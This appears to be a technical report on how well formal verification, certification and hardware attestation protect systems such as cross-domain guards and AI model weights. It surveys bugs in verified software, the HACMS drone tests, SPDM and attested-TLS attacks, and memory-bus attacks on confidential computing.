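lean-zip is a library for compressing and unpacking files, written in Lean. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison of Lean FRO built it between February and April 2026 with about 660 sessions of the AI programming tool Claude Code. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, announced that an AI had proved the code correct "for every possible input".

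One of the main theorems states that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This theorem is useful but weaker than it may sound. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file made by other means. lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format and its checksums.

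*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an April 2026 test of the library. The tester removed the theorems and documentation in case the AI agent looking for errors gave up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against similar software. It found no memory errors in the generated application code, but it found two errors elsewhere.

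One error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If a file's stated size is the largest possible, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too big for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes into that space. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this overflow.

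The other error was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which had no specification or theorems. It used the size stated in a file without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual file.

Neither error contradicts a theorem about lean-zip, although the post's title suggests that a proof failed. A server using lean-zip could still crash when it opens a ZIP file. In a guard that unpacks archives from another domain, the unverified archive reader would be the first code to handle an attacker's file.

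An error in the Monad blockchain came from a gap between the verified model and the code. Monad accepts transactions before it works out their effects, so it must ensure that each sender will still be able to pay the fee. Category Labs proved this for a model in Rocq, and the work exposed design errors before anyone had written the code. Programmers then implemented the design in C++ without a proof that the code matched the model. A separate feature, poorly explained to the rest of the team, had just changed what the program gets when it reads an account's balance, and the new code did not allow for this. As a result, one machine on the test network crashed when a transaction could not pay its fee.

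The developers fixed the error long before the main network opened and later proved that the C++ function matches the model. They also describe two faults that their theorem would not have caught. The system cancelled some transactions unnecessarily, and an untrusted account could make a whole transaction fail. Both faults could occur while every fee was still paid, and nobody had stated a requirement that ruled them out.

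### The errors by place

| Place | Errors | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 2 | Monad |
| Specification | 8 | CompCert's description of the processor (2), HACL* (2), libcrux (2), IronFleet, Chapar |
| Proof or tool | 4 | IronFleet's tools (3), libcrux |
| Unverified neighbouring code | 24 | Verdi and Chapar (9), CompCert's front end (6), libcrux and hpke-rs (6), FSCQ, lean-zip, Monad |
| Compiler or runtime | 3 | Verdi's stack memory, Chapar's standard library, Lean's runtime |
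| Configuration | 0 | None |

The errors in the table total 41. This leaves out the errors in HACL*'s stubs, which Bhargavan does not count, and the CompCert crashes, whose location Yang and colleagues do not give. It also leaves out later findings in Symbolic Software's tally. None of these studies examined how customers had set up a deployed product, so the zero for configuration does not mean that configurations are safe.

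### How far the pattern can be trusted

Size alone does not explain why the neighbouring code has the most errors. All the errors that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools that typically had only a few hundred lines. HACL*'s stubs make up little more than 1% of its C and assembly code. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Verified code breaks its proved property only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tool contains another that hides it, whereas a single mistake is enough in unverified code.

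But code that deals with networks and disks is also error-prone in systems without any proofs. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sorted a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. They counted 46 errors in communication, recovery and the saving of data, and 12 in the protocols. If the verified prototypes had the same ratio, their 11 shim-layer errors would go with about three protocol errors. The chance of finding none when the expected number is 2.9 is

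e^(−2.9) ≈ 0.055,

or between 5% and 6%. The proofs therefore probably did prevent protocol errors, but these counts alone don't settle it. The calculation is rough, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.

A protocol proof would cover few of the bugs in the same reports. Protocol errors made up 12 of the 555 reports, or about 2%, while management tools and storage on individual servers accounted for 70%.

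Verified code also has a clean record partly because of how faults are classified. If a program with a checked proof misbehaves, investigators will trace the fault to the specification, the tool, the runtime or some assumption, because a correct proof rules out any other cause. However often the program fails, none of the failures are counted against the verified code. A buyer learns more from the number of failures in the whole product and the share of the product that the proof covers.

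The errors people find also depend on where they look. The studies of CompCert and the distributed systems are the most convincing because both teams searched hard inside the verified parts. The test of lean-zip lasted less than a day, and Symbolic Software was trying to disprove a competitor's claims. Few verified systems are available to study, and several in the table were prototypes with hardly any users to report errors.

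Category Labs describes a way to estimate how many errors remain, which biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If two teams search independently and find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the total is roughly

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one team finds ten errors in a guard, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 20, of which the teams know 14. If both teams start with the neighbouring code, they will find more of the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. For most of the systems in the table, only one team has published a search, so nobody can make this estimate.

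In response to the 16 errors they had found, Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the unverified parts and the verification tools. The tests simulate lost and duplicated packets, failed disk writes and crashed provers, and they introduce errors to see whether the specification excludes them. They detect 13 of the 16 errors. One of the three they miss is the exhaustion of stack memory in Verdi.

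## How have verified systems fared under attack, in use and in certification?

Besides avoiding errors in its code, a product has to withstand attackers, and somebody has to keep its proofs current after release. The best evidence on attacks comes from a US military research programme, whose professional attackers easily took over a drone and a helicopter but failed after researchers rebuilt the software. A survey of 32 systems covers verified software in use. Governments judge cross-domain products mainly by certification and laboratory tests, and even the highest level of the main certification scheme does not require a proof about the code.

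### A drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three phases of 18 months each. Researchers tried their methods on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots.

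The attackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. They could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers.

The original quadcopter had no security features. Researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code in languages that rule out errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. They also proved that the new software drops every malformed or unauthenticated message. This version did not yet use seL4.

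In the second phase, the team put seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and plans the route. A separate computer keeps the vehicle stable. One partition of the mission computer held the security-critical code, and the other ran Linux and camera software, which the team left unverified because real vehicles contain such software.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter themselves. They moved the existing mission software into a virtual machine on seL4, split it into several parts, and then rewrote the critical parts to run directly on the kernel. One component holds the cryptographic keys, and every command has to pass through it to reach the flight computer, much as answers pass through the guard in the example gateway. The network code remained ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could alter packets, but the component with the keys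 would reject them.

A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand. A tool called CAmkES generated the configuration from a description of the components and their connections. It also produced a proof that the configuration permits only those connections.

| Test | What the attackers had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Documents, source code and remote access | Six weeks | Control of both vehicles |
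| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The same | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Both vehicles after phase 2 | The same, plus administrator control of the Linux partition | Six weeks | Camera software destroyed, flight unaffected |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Hostile camera software and an infected USB stick | One flight | Some subsystems compromised, flight safe |

### What the attacks leave open

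These tests were demanding. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the attackers took part in design meetings. They also started with control of the Linux partition, so they could spend all their time trying to break out of it.

However, the programme never gave the attackers a version with the same partitions and authentication but an unverified kernel. The team had changed the architecture, the programming languages and the kernel, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The quadcopter had resisted six weeks of attack before seL4 was installed.

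One demonstration came closer to a controlled comparison. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes attackers who entered an unprotected drone through the camera's Wi-Fi link, replaced its encryption keys and took control. In the partitioned version, they could still disrupt the camera but could not reach the keys or the flight controls. This supports the partitioning, but the demonstration covered only one line of attack.

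The number of tests was also small. Suppose the attackers had the same chance p of success against the rebuilt quadcopter at the end of each phase. The probability of three failures in a row is

(1 − p)³,

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. The three failures alone therefore can't exclude even a fifty-fifty chance of success in the next test. Most of the confidence has to come from the argument about the architecture. The tests were a useful check on whether that argument had overlooked something.

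The rules excluded physical attacks, hardware faults and radio jamming. The attackers had to take over or disrupt the vehicle, and slowly leaking secrets through timing would have achieved neither. The results are therefore better evidence about integrity than about confidentiality, which the owner of model weights needs most.

DARPA's *HACMS* claims that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition", which goes beyond what was proved. The camera software ran in a virtual machine, and seL4's security theorems did not cover the Arm version of the kernel that supports virtual machines. The kernel's developers also acknowledged that the argument from its theorems to the security of the whole vehicle was still informal.

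In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited anyone to attack it. Gernot (2021) told seL4's mailing list that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively", and Air & Space Forces Magazine called the software "unhackable". But neither says how many people tried or for how long, so the event adds little evidence beyond the six-week tests. DARPA's statement that nobody has yet hacked the system has the same weakness.

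### Thirty-two systems in use

In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to verified software after release. They searched the literature and circulated a questionnaire, which drew answers about 20 systems, ten of them relevant. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates. They kept the 32 that had been deployed and had a mathematical proof of specified properties, and they describe 11 of these in detail. They defined deployment broadly, counting any system the public could download. Of the 32, 21 were still in use or under development.

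The effort ranged from three person-months for CoCon, a conference management system, to 250 person-years for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Four teams reported that verification had reduced their costs. Fourteen reported performance problems in the finished software or the proof tools. Seven thought an average developer would find their methods difficult.

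iFACTS has the best maintenance record. British air-traffic controllers have used this set of tools since 2011, and its engineers had to prove every change correct before adding it to the code. A complete run of the proof took three hours, but rechecking a small change could take seconds. seL4's developers reported that verifying a large new feature took less than a tenth of the original effort.

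These may be unusually well-run projects. Huang and colleagues struggled to find out whether other teams had verified their updates at all, and many teams seem to have stopped after the first proof. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that re-verification can cost 90% less than the original work therefore describes what good teams have achieved and is a poor basis for another team's budget.

In the survey, 22 of the teams reported that their verified systems depended on something unverified. CoCon had a proof of confidentiality for its core, but a bug in its unverified web interface made privacy violations possible at the second conference that used it, which had about 110 users. The survey doesn't compare failure rates with those of similar unverified software, so it can't show how many defects the proofs prevented.

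Some verified products had trouble finding users. Most Eiffel programmers still use the language's old data-structure library instead of the verified replacement, because their existing code depends on the old one. ExpressOS, a verified kernel for Android phones, also had trouble finding users, although its developers had examined 383 known vulnerabilities and concluded that their design would prevent 364 of them, or 95%.

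Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources mostly report successes, but still conclude that few people who have practised formal verification on a real system would go back to working without it. A sample of completed projects can't support that claim, because it leaves out the teams that gave up.

### What a Common Criteria level means

Governments often rely on the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The developer writes a "security target", which states what the product is supposed to protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) indicate how thorough the check was. In the 2022 edition, they run from "functionally tested" at EAL1 to "formally verified design and tested" at EAL7.

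The seL4 project's summary of the standard shows what developers must supply at the upper levels. "Semi-formal" here means written in a restricted notation with a defined meaning, such as a state diagram.

| Level | Security policy | Functional specification | Design | Link to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | No formal model | Complete, in ordinary language | Divided into modules | Evaluators see the code |
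| EAL5 | No formal model | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Evaluators see the code |
| EAL6 | Formal model | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Complete mapping, informal |
| EAL7 | Formal model | Formal | Formal | Complete mapping, informal |

Developers first have to use formal methods at EAL6, which requires a mathematical model of the security policy. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria changed this requirement to a formal model of the product's security functions, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) by atsec, a company that evaluates products. At EAL7, the highest level, developers also have to prove that the policy, the functional specification and the design correspond to each other. They can explain informally how the code follows the design, so a product can reach EAL7 without a proof about its code.

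Few products have been certified at the highest levels. In 2008, US authorities certified INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel from Green Hills Software, at EAL6+ (the plus sign means it also met some extra requirements). Fox-IT's data diode, which has far less for evaluators to check, is certified at EAL7+.

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how carefully evaluators checked the developer's claims, and a modest claim is easier to check. An EAL7 certificate for a data diode doesn't cover the content that passes through the diode. The developer of an EAL4 guard may claim that it inspects every message, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker. A buyer who compares only the levels might choose the wrong device.

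### Raise the Bar

The main requirements for systems that protect US classified information come from Raise the Bar, a strategy of the National Security Agency's cross-domain office. The NSA applies it to all cross-domain solutions that protect such information and to all those sold for export. According to Green Hills Software, the first version dates from 2018, and a White House memorandum of January 2022 requires agencies to report their progress towards compliance. Slides from CSIAC (2024), a US Defense Department information centre, list a July 2022 version of the detailed requirements.

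Public descriptions of cross-domain solutions emphasise redundancy, filtering and testing. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* lists the design principles as redundant, always invoked and non-bypassable: data passes through more than one safeguard, the safeguards examine every transfer, and no route leads around them. Owl's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* explains that products for military or intelligence use must also pass a laboratory assessment that the NSA's office administers. Those that pass can go on a "Baseline List" of approved solutions.

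None of these descriptions mentions a requirement for formal proof. They are summaries, some by companies that sell the products, so the detailed requirements could still include formal evidence for some components.

Redundancy and proof protect against different mistakes. If each of two filters misses one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one attack in 10,000. But if half of the attacks that get past one also get past the other, perhaps because both teams misunderstood the file format in the same way, the pair will miss one in 200. A proof that a filter follows its rules eliminates programming errors but not mistakes in the rules themselves. A second filter whose designers wrote their own rules might stop attacks that exploit either kind of mistake, but this isn't guaranteed.

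Raise the Bar can also make formal verification harder. Owl Cyber Defense writes in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* that the strategy has led to more complex designs, and complexity makes proofs harder. The two approaches fit together best on the "non-bypassable" principle, because proofs of intransitive noninterference address whether a security control can be bypassed.

### Why certificates and proofs diverge

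A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. The certificate for INTEGRITY-178B covers a specific release on one circuit board with a PowerPC processor. A customer who runs a later release on a different board can't rely on that certificate, even if the newer product is better.

Security patches make this a practical problem. Suppose the developer in the example buys a certified gateway, and researchers then find a flaw in its network driver. The developer can keep the certified version, with its known flaw, or install an uncertified patched version. The Common Criteria has a shorter procedure for minor changes, in which the vendor reports what has changed and how it affects security. Larger changes require another evaluation, and attackers may exploit the flaw before it is finished.

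A proof also covers only one version, but a computer can recheck it after each change, as iFACTS showed. This works only if the team repairs the proof whenever the check fails. Otherwise, the product will end up with an outdated proof, just as it might with an outdated certificate.

Misconfiguration can undermine both a system's certificate and its proof. If an administrator opens an extra channel through a certified guard, the certificate no longer describes the installed system, and the proof may no longer apply to it. Daughety and colleagues point out that security misconfiguration ranked fifth among the most critical application risks in a 2021 list by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security.

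The word "formal" can mislead a buyer who moves between standards. According to the seL4 project, "formal verification" in ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, can include testing as long as the specification is formal. The project has an interest in distinguishing its own proofs from weaker evidence.

### What certification adds

Certification also covers matters that proofs about the code don't address. The Common Criteria has five classes of evidence besides product development, including tests, life-cycle support and vulnerability assessment. Evaluators examine how the vendor controls changes to the source code, whether the manual explains safe installation, and how the product reaches the customer, because a proof about the code doesn't protect a customer if an attacker replaces the verified binary during delivery.

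Manuals matter because proofs depend on conditions that users have to meet, such as the restricted configuration that seL4's confidentiality theorem assumes. Engineers who haven't read the theorem need instructions for meeting those conditions.

This extra work also complicates cost comparisons. Huang and colleagues repeat an estimate that seL4 and its proof of functional correctness cost $362 per line of code, against a customary $1,000 per line for EAL6, and take this as a sign that verified software can be cheaper than traditional high-assurance software. But seL4's figure covers only the design, the code and the proof, and a certificate also requires the other classes of evidence.

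An independent evaluator can also check whether the vendor describes its proofs accurately. An evaluator who reran libcrux's proofs and inspected its build settings would probably have noticed the modules that the proof tool skipped.

The aviation industry has rules for this kind of examination. Under DO-333, a supplement to its software standard DO-178C, developers who use formal methods must show that the methods are sound and justify every assumption in each analysis. Another supplement, DO-330, covers whether the verification tools are reliable enough. Neither the Common Criteria levels nor the public accounts of Raise the Bar emphasize the assumptions behind a proof as much.

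Certification and proof can also work together. For the processor in the Turnstile guard, reviewers checked whether the proved model matched the real microcode.

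## Can verification cover the hardware and the links to AI accelerators?

Owners of AI models can rarely inspect the chips that hold their weights as closely as Turnstile's reviewers could inspect its processor, so they rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself. Researchers have found serious mistakes in the protocols that carry these statements and proved some of the repairs correct. They have proved much less about the chips. In 2025, three research teams used cheap equipment to defeat the memory protection of current server processors.

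### How a virtual machine comes to trust a GPU

Suppose the developer in the example runs the weights domain on rented servers and doesn't want the cloud company to read the weights. The model then runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both originally covered only the processor and its memory. But most AI accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), and a GPU needs the weights unencrypted in its own memory to compute with them. NVIDIA therefore extended the protection to its GPUs, beginning with the Hopper generation.

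NVIDIA has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest for the H100, a Hopper GPU, by intercepting its driver's communications and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. In simplified form, the virtual machine and the GPU establish trust as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
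2. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It then creates a second key pair, the attestation key, and certifies it with the first.
3. The driver in the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU. They agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
4. A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected memory and most of the control registers.
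5. A verifier program in the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.
6. The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with the values that NVIDIA publishes. If they match, programs may use the GPU.
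7. A key server outside the cloud company's control examines the evidence about the virtual machine and the GPU. If it is satisfied, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the journey to the GPU.

The attestation key in step 2 depends on the firmware:

attestation key = KDF(device secret, hash(firmware)).

Different firmware therefore produces a different key, and an attacker who changes the firmware can't sign reports with the old one.

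Step 7 may involve several companies. In Intel's version, Intel's service checks the evidence about the virtual machine, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the same principle for companies that run somebody else's model on their own machines. The model's weights stay encrypted until the key server has accepted the evidence. NVIDIA acknowledges that this arrangement doesn't protect against flaws in the application or an operator who switches the machine off, and doesn't secure the network between applications.

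For step 8, the virtual machine puts encrypted data into ordinary shared memory called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each side keeps its own message counter and uses it in the encryption. If an attacker replays an old message, the counters no longer agree and decryption fails.

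A large model usually occupies several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted, but the later Blackwell generation encrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights on every link and in GPU memory. It is less clear whether the memory chips beside the processor are encrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Hopper leaves them unencrypted and Blackwell encrypts them, but Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only NVLink when they describe what Blackwell's multi-GPU mode adds.

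### What the evidence establishes

A matching measurement shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is correct. The NVIDIA team's article in ACM Queue places all the GPU's firmware inside the trusted computing base, so a flaw in any of it could expose the weights even if the GPU passes attestation.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that immutability and formal verification provide the foundation for a root of trust, the component where the chain of checks begins, but they do not state what NVIDIA has proved. *NVIDIA* (2023), by AdaCore, which sells verification tools, is more specific about one component. AdaCore worked with NVIDIA to write part of SPDM 1.1 in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove a program free of run-time errors. Such code, like the verified parsers in Hyper-V, removes a common way to attack privileged firmware but does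 not assure the rest of it.

Gu and colleagues also tested what an attacker who controls the host can learn from an H100 by trying to read all 4.2 million addresses in the GPU's register area. With protection switched on, 1,042 addresses still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't say whether the readable ones matter.

Gu and colleagues then examined six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for management commands, NVIDIA encrypts the contents but not most of the surrounding metadata. An attacker can therefore track each command's stage and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue pointers. On another route, large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. They couldn't judge the route used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs,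 because its software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

None of these leaks gives an attacker the weights, but under the purge definition of noninterference, each is a forbidden flow from the virtual machine to the host. Anyone proving confidentiality for this design would first have to list such signals as exceptions.

### SPDM and the attack between modes

SPDM, the protocol in step 3, comes from the DMTF, an industry standards group whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. Cremers, Dax and Naska found in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* that the only published security analysis of the protocol was a three-page discussion of threats, which recommended, among other things, using stronger authentication schemes.

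SPDM borrows many ideas from TLS 1.3, but the proofs for TLS 1.3 don't carry over to it. In SPDM, the two sides first negotiate versions and algorithms. The requester may then ask for certificates and measurements, in several possible orders, before it opens a session. It can also go back to earlier steps or hold several sessions at once. Signatures cover a transcript of earlier messages, and SPDM uses several transcripts, filtered differently for different purposes. Cremers and colleagues consider SPDM more complex than TLS 1.3.

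The parties can authenticate a session with certificates, pre-installed public keys or a pre-shared symmetric key. In 2023 the team modelled all three modes of version 1.2.1 in Tamarin and proved several core properties. But they modelled each mode separately, so the analysis could not find an attack that begins in one mode and ends in another.

The same three researchers closed this gap in a later paper, *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*. They combined the modes in one model, which they describe as one of the most complex Tamarin models so far, and Tamarin found an attack that completely breaks authentication with pre-shared keys.

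The attack works because the certificate-based mode, unlike the pre-shared-key mode, lets anyone start an exchange, and the responder decides afterwards whether to demand a signature. An attacker with no credentials starts a certificate-based exchange, which gives both sides temporary keys, and then sends the closing message of the pre-shared-key mode. The responder checks this message with the temporary keys, which the attacker knows, and then treats the attacker as the holder of the pre-shared key.

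The attack worked on the DMTF's reference implementation, which other developers build their products on. The DMTF recorded it as a critical vulnerability, with a score of 9 out of 10. The repair ties the closing message to the mode in which the session began. Cremers and colleagues proved in Tamarin that the repaired protocol as a whole has no attacks of this kind, and the DMTF adopted the repair in the implementation and the standard.

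The attack affects devices that must authenticate the sender of their commands. By default, SPDM authenticates only the responder (the GPU in the sequence above), so an intruder would gain little from the attack there. Some devices avoid the problem by not supporting sessions. The SPDM commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for its network devices can fetch certificates and measurements but cannot set up a key. Such a device can prove which firmware it runs, but another protocol has to encrypt its traffic.

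The proof also covers only the standard. Nobody has published a refinement proof connecting the standard to the firmware in a GPU, so the model-code gap described earlier remains.

On the processor side, *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) models AMD's interface in Tamarin and presents both proofs and attacks. The main weakness was that messages between a virtual machine and the security processor don't identify the physical machine. If a virtual machine moves to a vulnerable machine, its attestation reports may no longer be reliable.

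### A genuine report about the wrong machine

The key server in step 7 usually connects to the virtual machine over TLS. Attested TLS combines that connection with an attestation report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and a valid report are not enough if they describe different endpoints.

Suppose the report contains only a hash of the software and the key server's nonce:

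report = sign(attestation key; software hash, nonce).

An attacker opens one connection to the key server and another to a genuine confidential machine. The attacker passes the key server's nonce to the machine and returns the machine's attestation report to the key server. The report is fresh and true, but the key server sends the decryption key to the attacker. This relay attack has the same structure as Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder.

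The remedy is to include the machine's TLS public key, pk:

report = sign(attestation key; software hash, nonce, hash(pk)).

The attacker can't use this report for its own connection without the matching private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a relay attack on such a design succeeds only if that private key or the attestation key leaks.

In a diversion attack, by contrast, the report and the TLS key belong together, but the machine isn't the one the client wanted to reach. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found such attacks on proposed forms of attested TLS in their ProVerif analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. A client that accepts a report in place of a server certificate has checked what the machine is running but not whose machine it is. An attacker who has compromised one machine of an approved type could then receive connections meant for all the others.

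Newer designs keep the two questions separate. The 2026 paper on session attestation proposes TL-SLatch, which leaves the ordinary certificate check in place and attests the temporary key the server uses for the current connection. *PRA-TLS* (2026) models another design in Tamarin, with separate goals for the freshness, integrity and authenticity of the evidence and for the link between the host's identity and its code. The last goal rules out relay attacks. Such models assume the attestation key stays secret unless the modeller includes a way for it to leak.

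### Why Spectre does not contradict a kernel proof

In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of leaks that affects most modern processors. A processor often predicts which instructions come next and starts running them before it can check the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the instructions may already have brought data into the cache. A program that measures how quickly it can read its own memory may then be able to work out which data those instructions used, including secret data.

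seL4's information-flow theorem and Spectre are compatible because they concern different machines. The kernel proof's model has a state s, made up of memory and registers. A real processor also has a hidden state h, which includes its caches and its record of earlier guesses. One step of the real machine has the form

(s, h) → (step(s, a), next(s, h, a)),

and takes a time that depends on both s and h. The processor handles s exactly as the model requires, since it discards the results of wrong guesses. The theorem about step is therefore still true. But it compares only what observers see in s, and an attacker with a clock can also learn about h. Functional correctness and integrity survive, because Spectre lets an attacker read secrets without changing anything in s. Confidentiality holds only against observers who can't measure time.

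Adding h to the model is difficult because manufacturers don't say what it contains. In *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts*, Huyghebaert, Keuchel and colleagues (2023) wanted processor manuals to include security guarantees that a proof can use. Their "universal contract" limits what any program, including an attacker's, can do. They proved one for RISC-V's memory protection and used it to verify a very small kernel that runs untrusted code. Their simplified processor model has two memory-protection entries instead of 16 or 64, and no virtual memory. The contract covers only integrity through direct channels. They note that current instruction-set specifications offer no guarantees about side-channel leakage, formal or informal, so a kernel proof can't rely on the specification to rule out such leaks.

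### Time protection in seL4

Time protection aims to keep one partition's hidden state from affecting another's timing. Qian Ge and colleagues presented a prototype for seL4 in 2019. It flushes hardware that partitions use in turn and divides hardware that is too large or too widely shared to flush.

When the kernel switches partitions, it empties the small caches and resets the branch predictor. The time this takes can also leak information, because emptying a cache takes longer if the previous partition changed much of its contents. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next partition. If a switch needs between 5 and 40 microseconds, it must always take 40. With time slices of one millisecond, switching would use about 4% of processor time.

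The kernel divides the large cache by choosing memory addresses. Each page of memory can occupy only certain places in the cache, and pages that compete for the same places have the same "colour". The number of colours is

cache size / (number of ways × page size),

where the number of ways is how many blocks can share one place. For a cache of two mebibytes with 16 ways and pages of four kibibytes, this gives 2,097,152 / (16 × 4,096) = 32 colours. If the guard has eight of them and the drivers have the other 24, the drivers can't push the guard's data out of the cache. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, since a shared copy would leave traces in the cache.

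These measures work only if the hardware can reset everything that affects timing, and Ge and colleagues found that ordinary processors can't. One leak remained on an Intel processor, apparently through the prefetcher, which loads data before a program accesses it. Software also has no general way to divide memory bandwidth among cores, so partitions running at the same time on different cores can signal to each other by slowing each other down. Nils Wistoff and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction that clears its hidden state, which closed the channels they measured. Mainstream server processors have no equivalent instruction with a documented guarantee.

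Trustworthy Systems reports that it has evaluated the mechanisms and is still formalising their correctness. In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof of time protection for a general model of an operating system, but it does not yet cover seL4's C code. The fixed waiting time also requires a proved upper limit on how long the kernel can take. The seL4 team has published such limits, but for the ARM11, an old processor.

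No comparable work covers the virtual machine and GPU together. To address the leak of transfer sizes, Gu and colleagues recommend handling transfers in constant time or adding random delays. The random delays would reduce the leak but not eliminate it, as in the NRL Pump.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

The encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP is meant to protect data in the server's memory modules, which lie outside the processor. In simplified form, the processor stores

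c = E(k, address, data).

The formula contains no counter, so the same data at the same address always produces the same c, and an old c remains valid if somebody puts it back. A counter for every block would prevent both problems, but it needs storage and extra memory accesses. With an eight-byte counter for each 64-byte block, one tebibyte of memory would need 128 gibibytes of counters. Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects single programs, originally kept such counters for a small memory region. Intel dropped them when it extended SGX to the large memories of servers.

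In 2025, three teams published attacks on this design. Each placed a small device between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Assumption that failed | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | After the checks at start-up, memory addresses lead where the processor expects | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Somebody who sees only encrypted memory traffic learns nothing useful | Intel SGX |
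| TEE.fail | DDR5 | The same, for newer memory and newer processors | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device that cost about $50. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks, working with the company Synkhronix on TEE.fail, and put the cost of each below $1,000.

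WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, which is worse than reading one machine's memory because anyone who holds such a key can sign reports that describe an unprotected computer as a confidential one. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs. An attacker can combine a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report, because nothing in the GPU's report ties it to a particular virtual machine.

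Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their products' threat models. This is consistent with their documentation but hard to reconcile with what buyers read elsewhere. In August 2025, weeks before the first of these attacks appeared, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "protection against basic physical attacks" as a goal for NVIDIA's GPUs, which they defined as ensuring that devices inserted on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory can't leak data or code. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. NVIDIA controls the encryption on the PCIe bus but depends on Intel and AMD to protect the server's DDR memory, so this goal relies on a guarantee that neither company gives.

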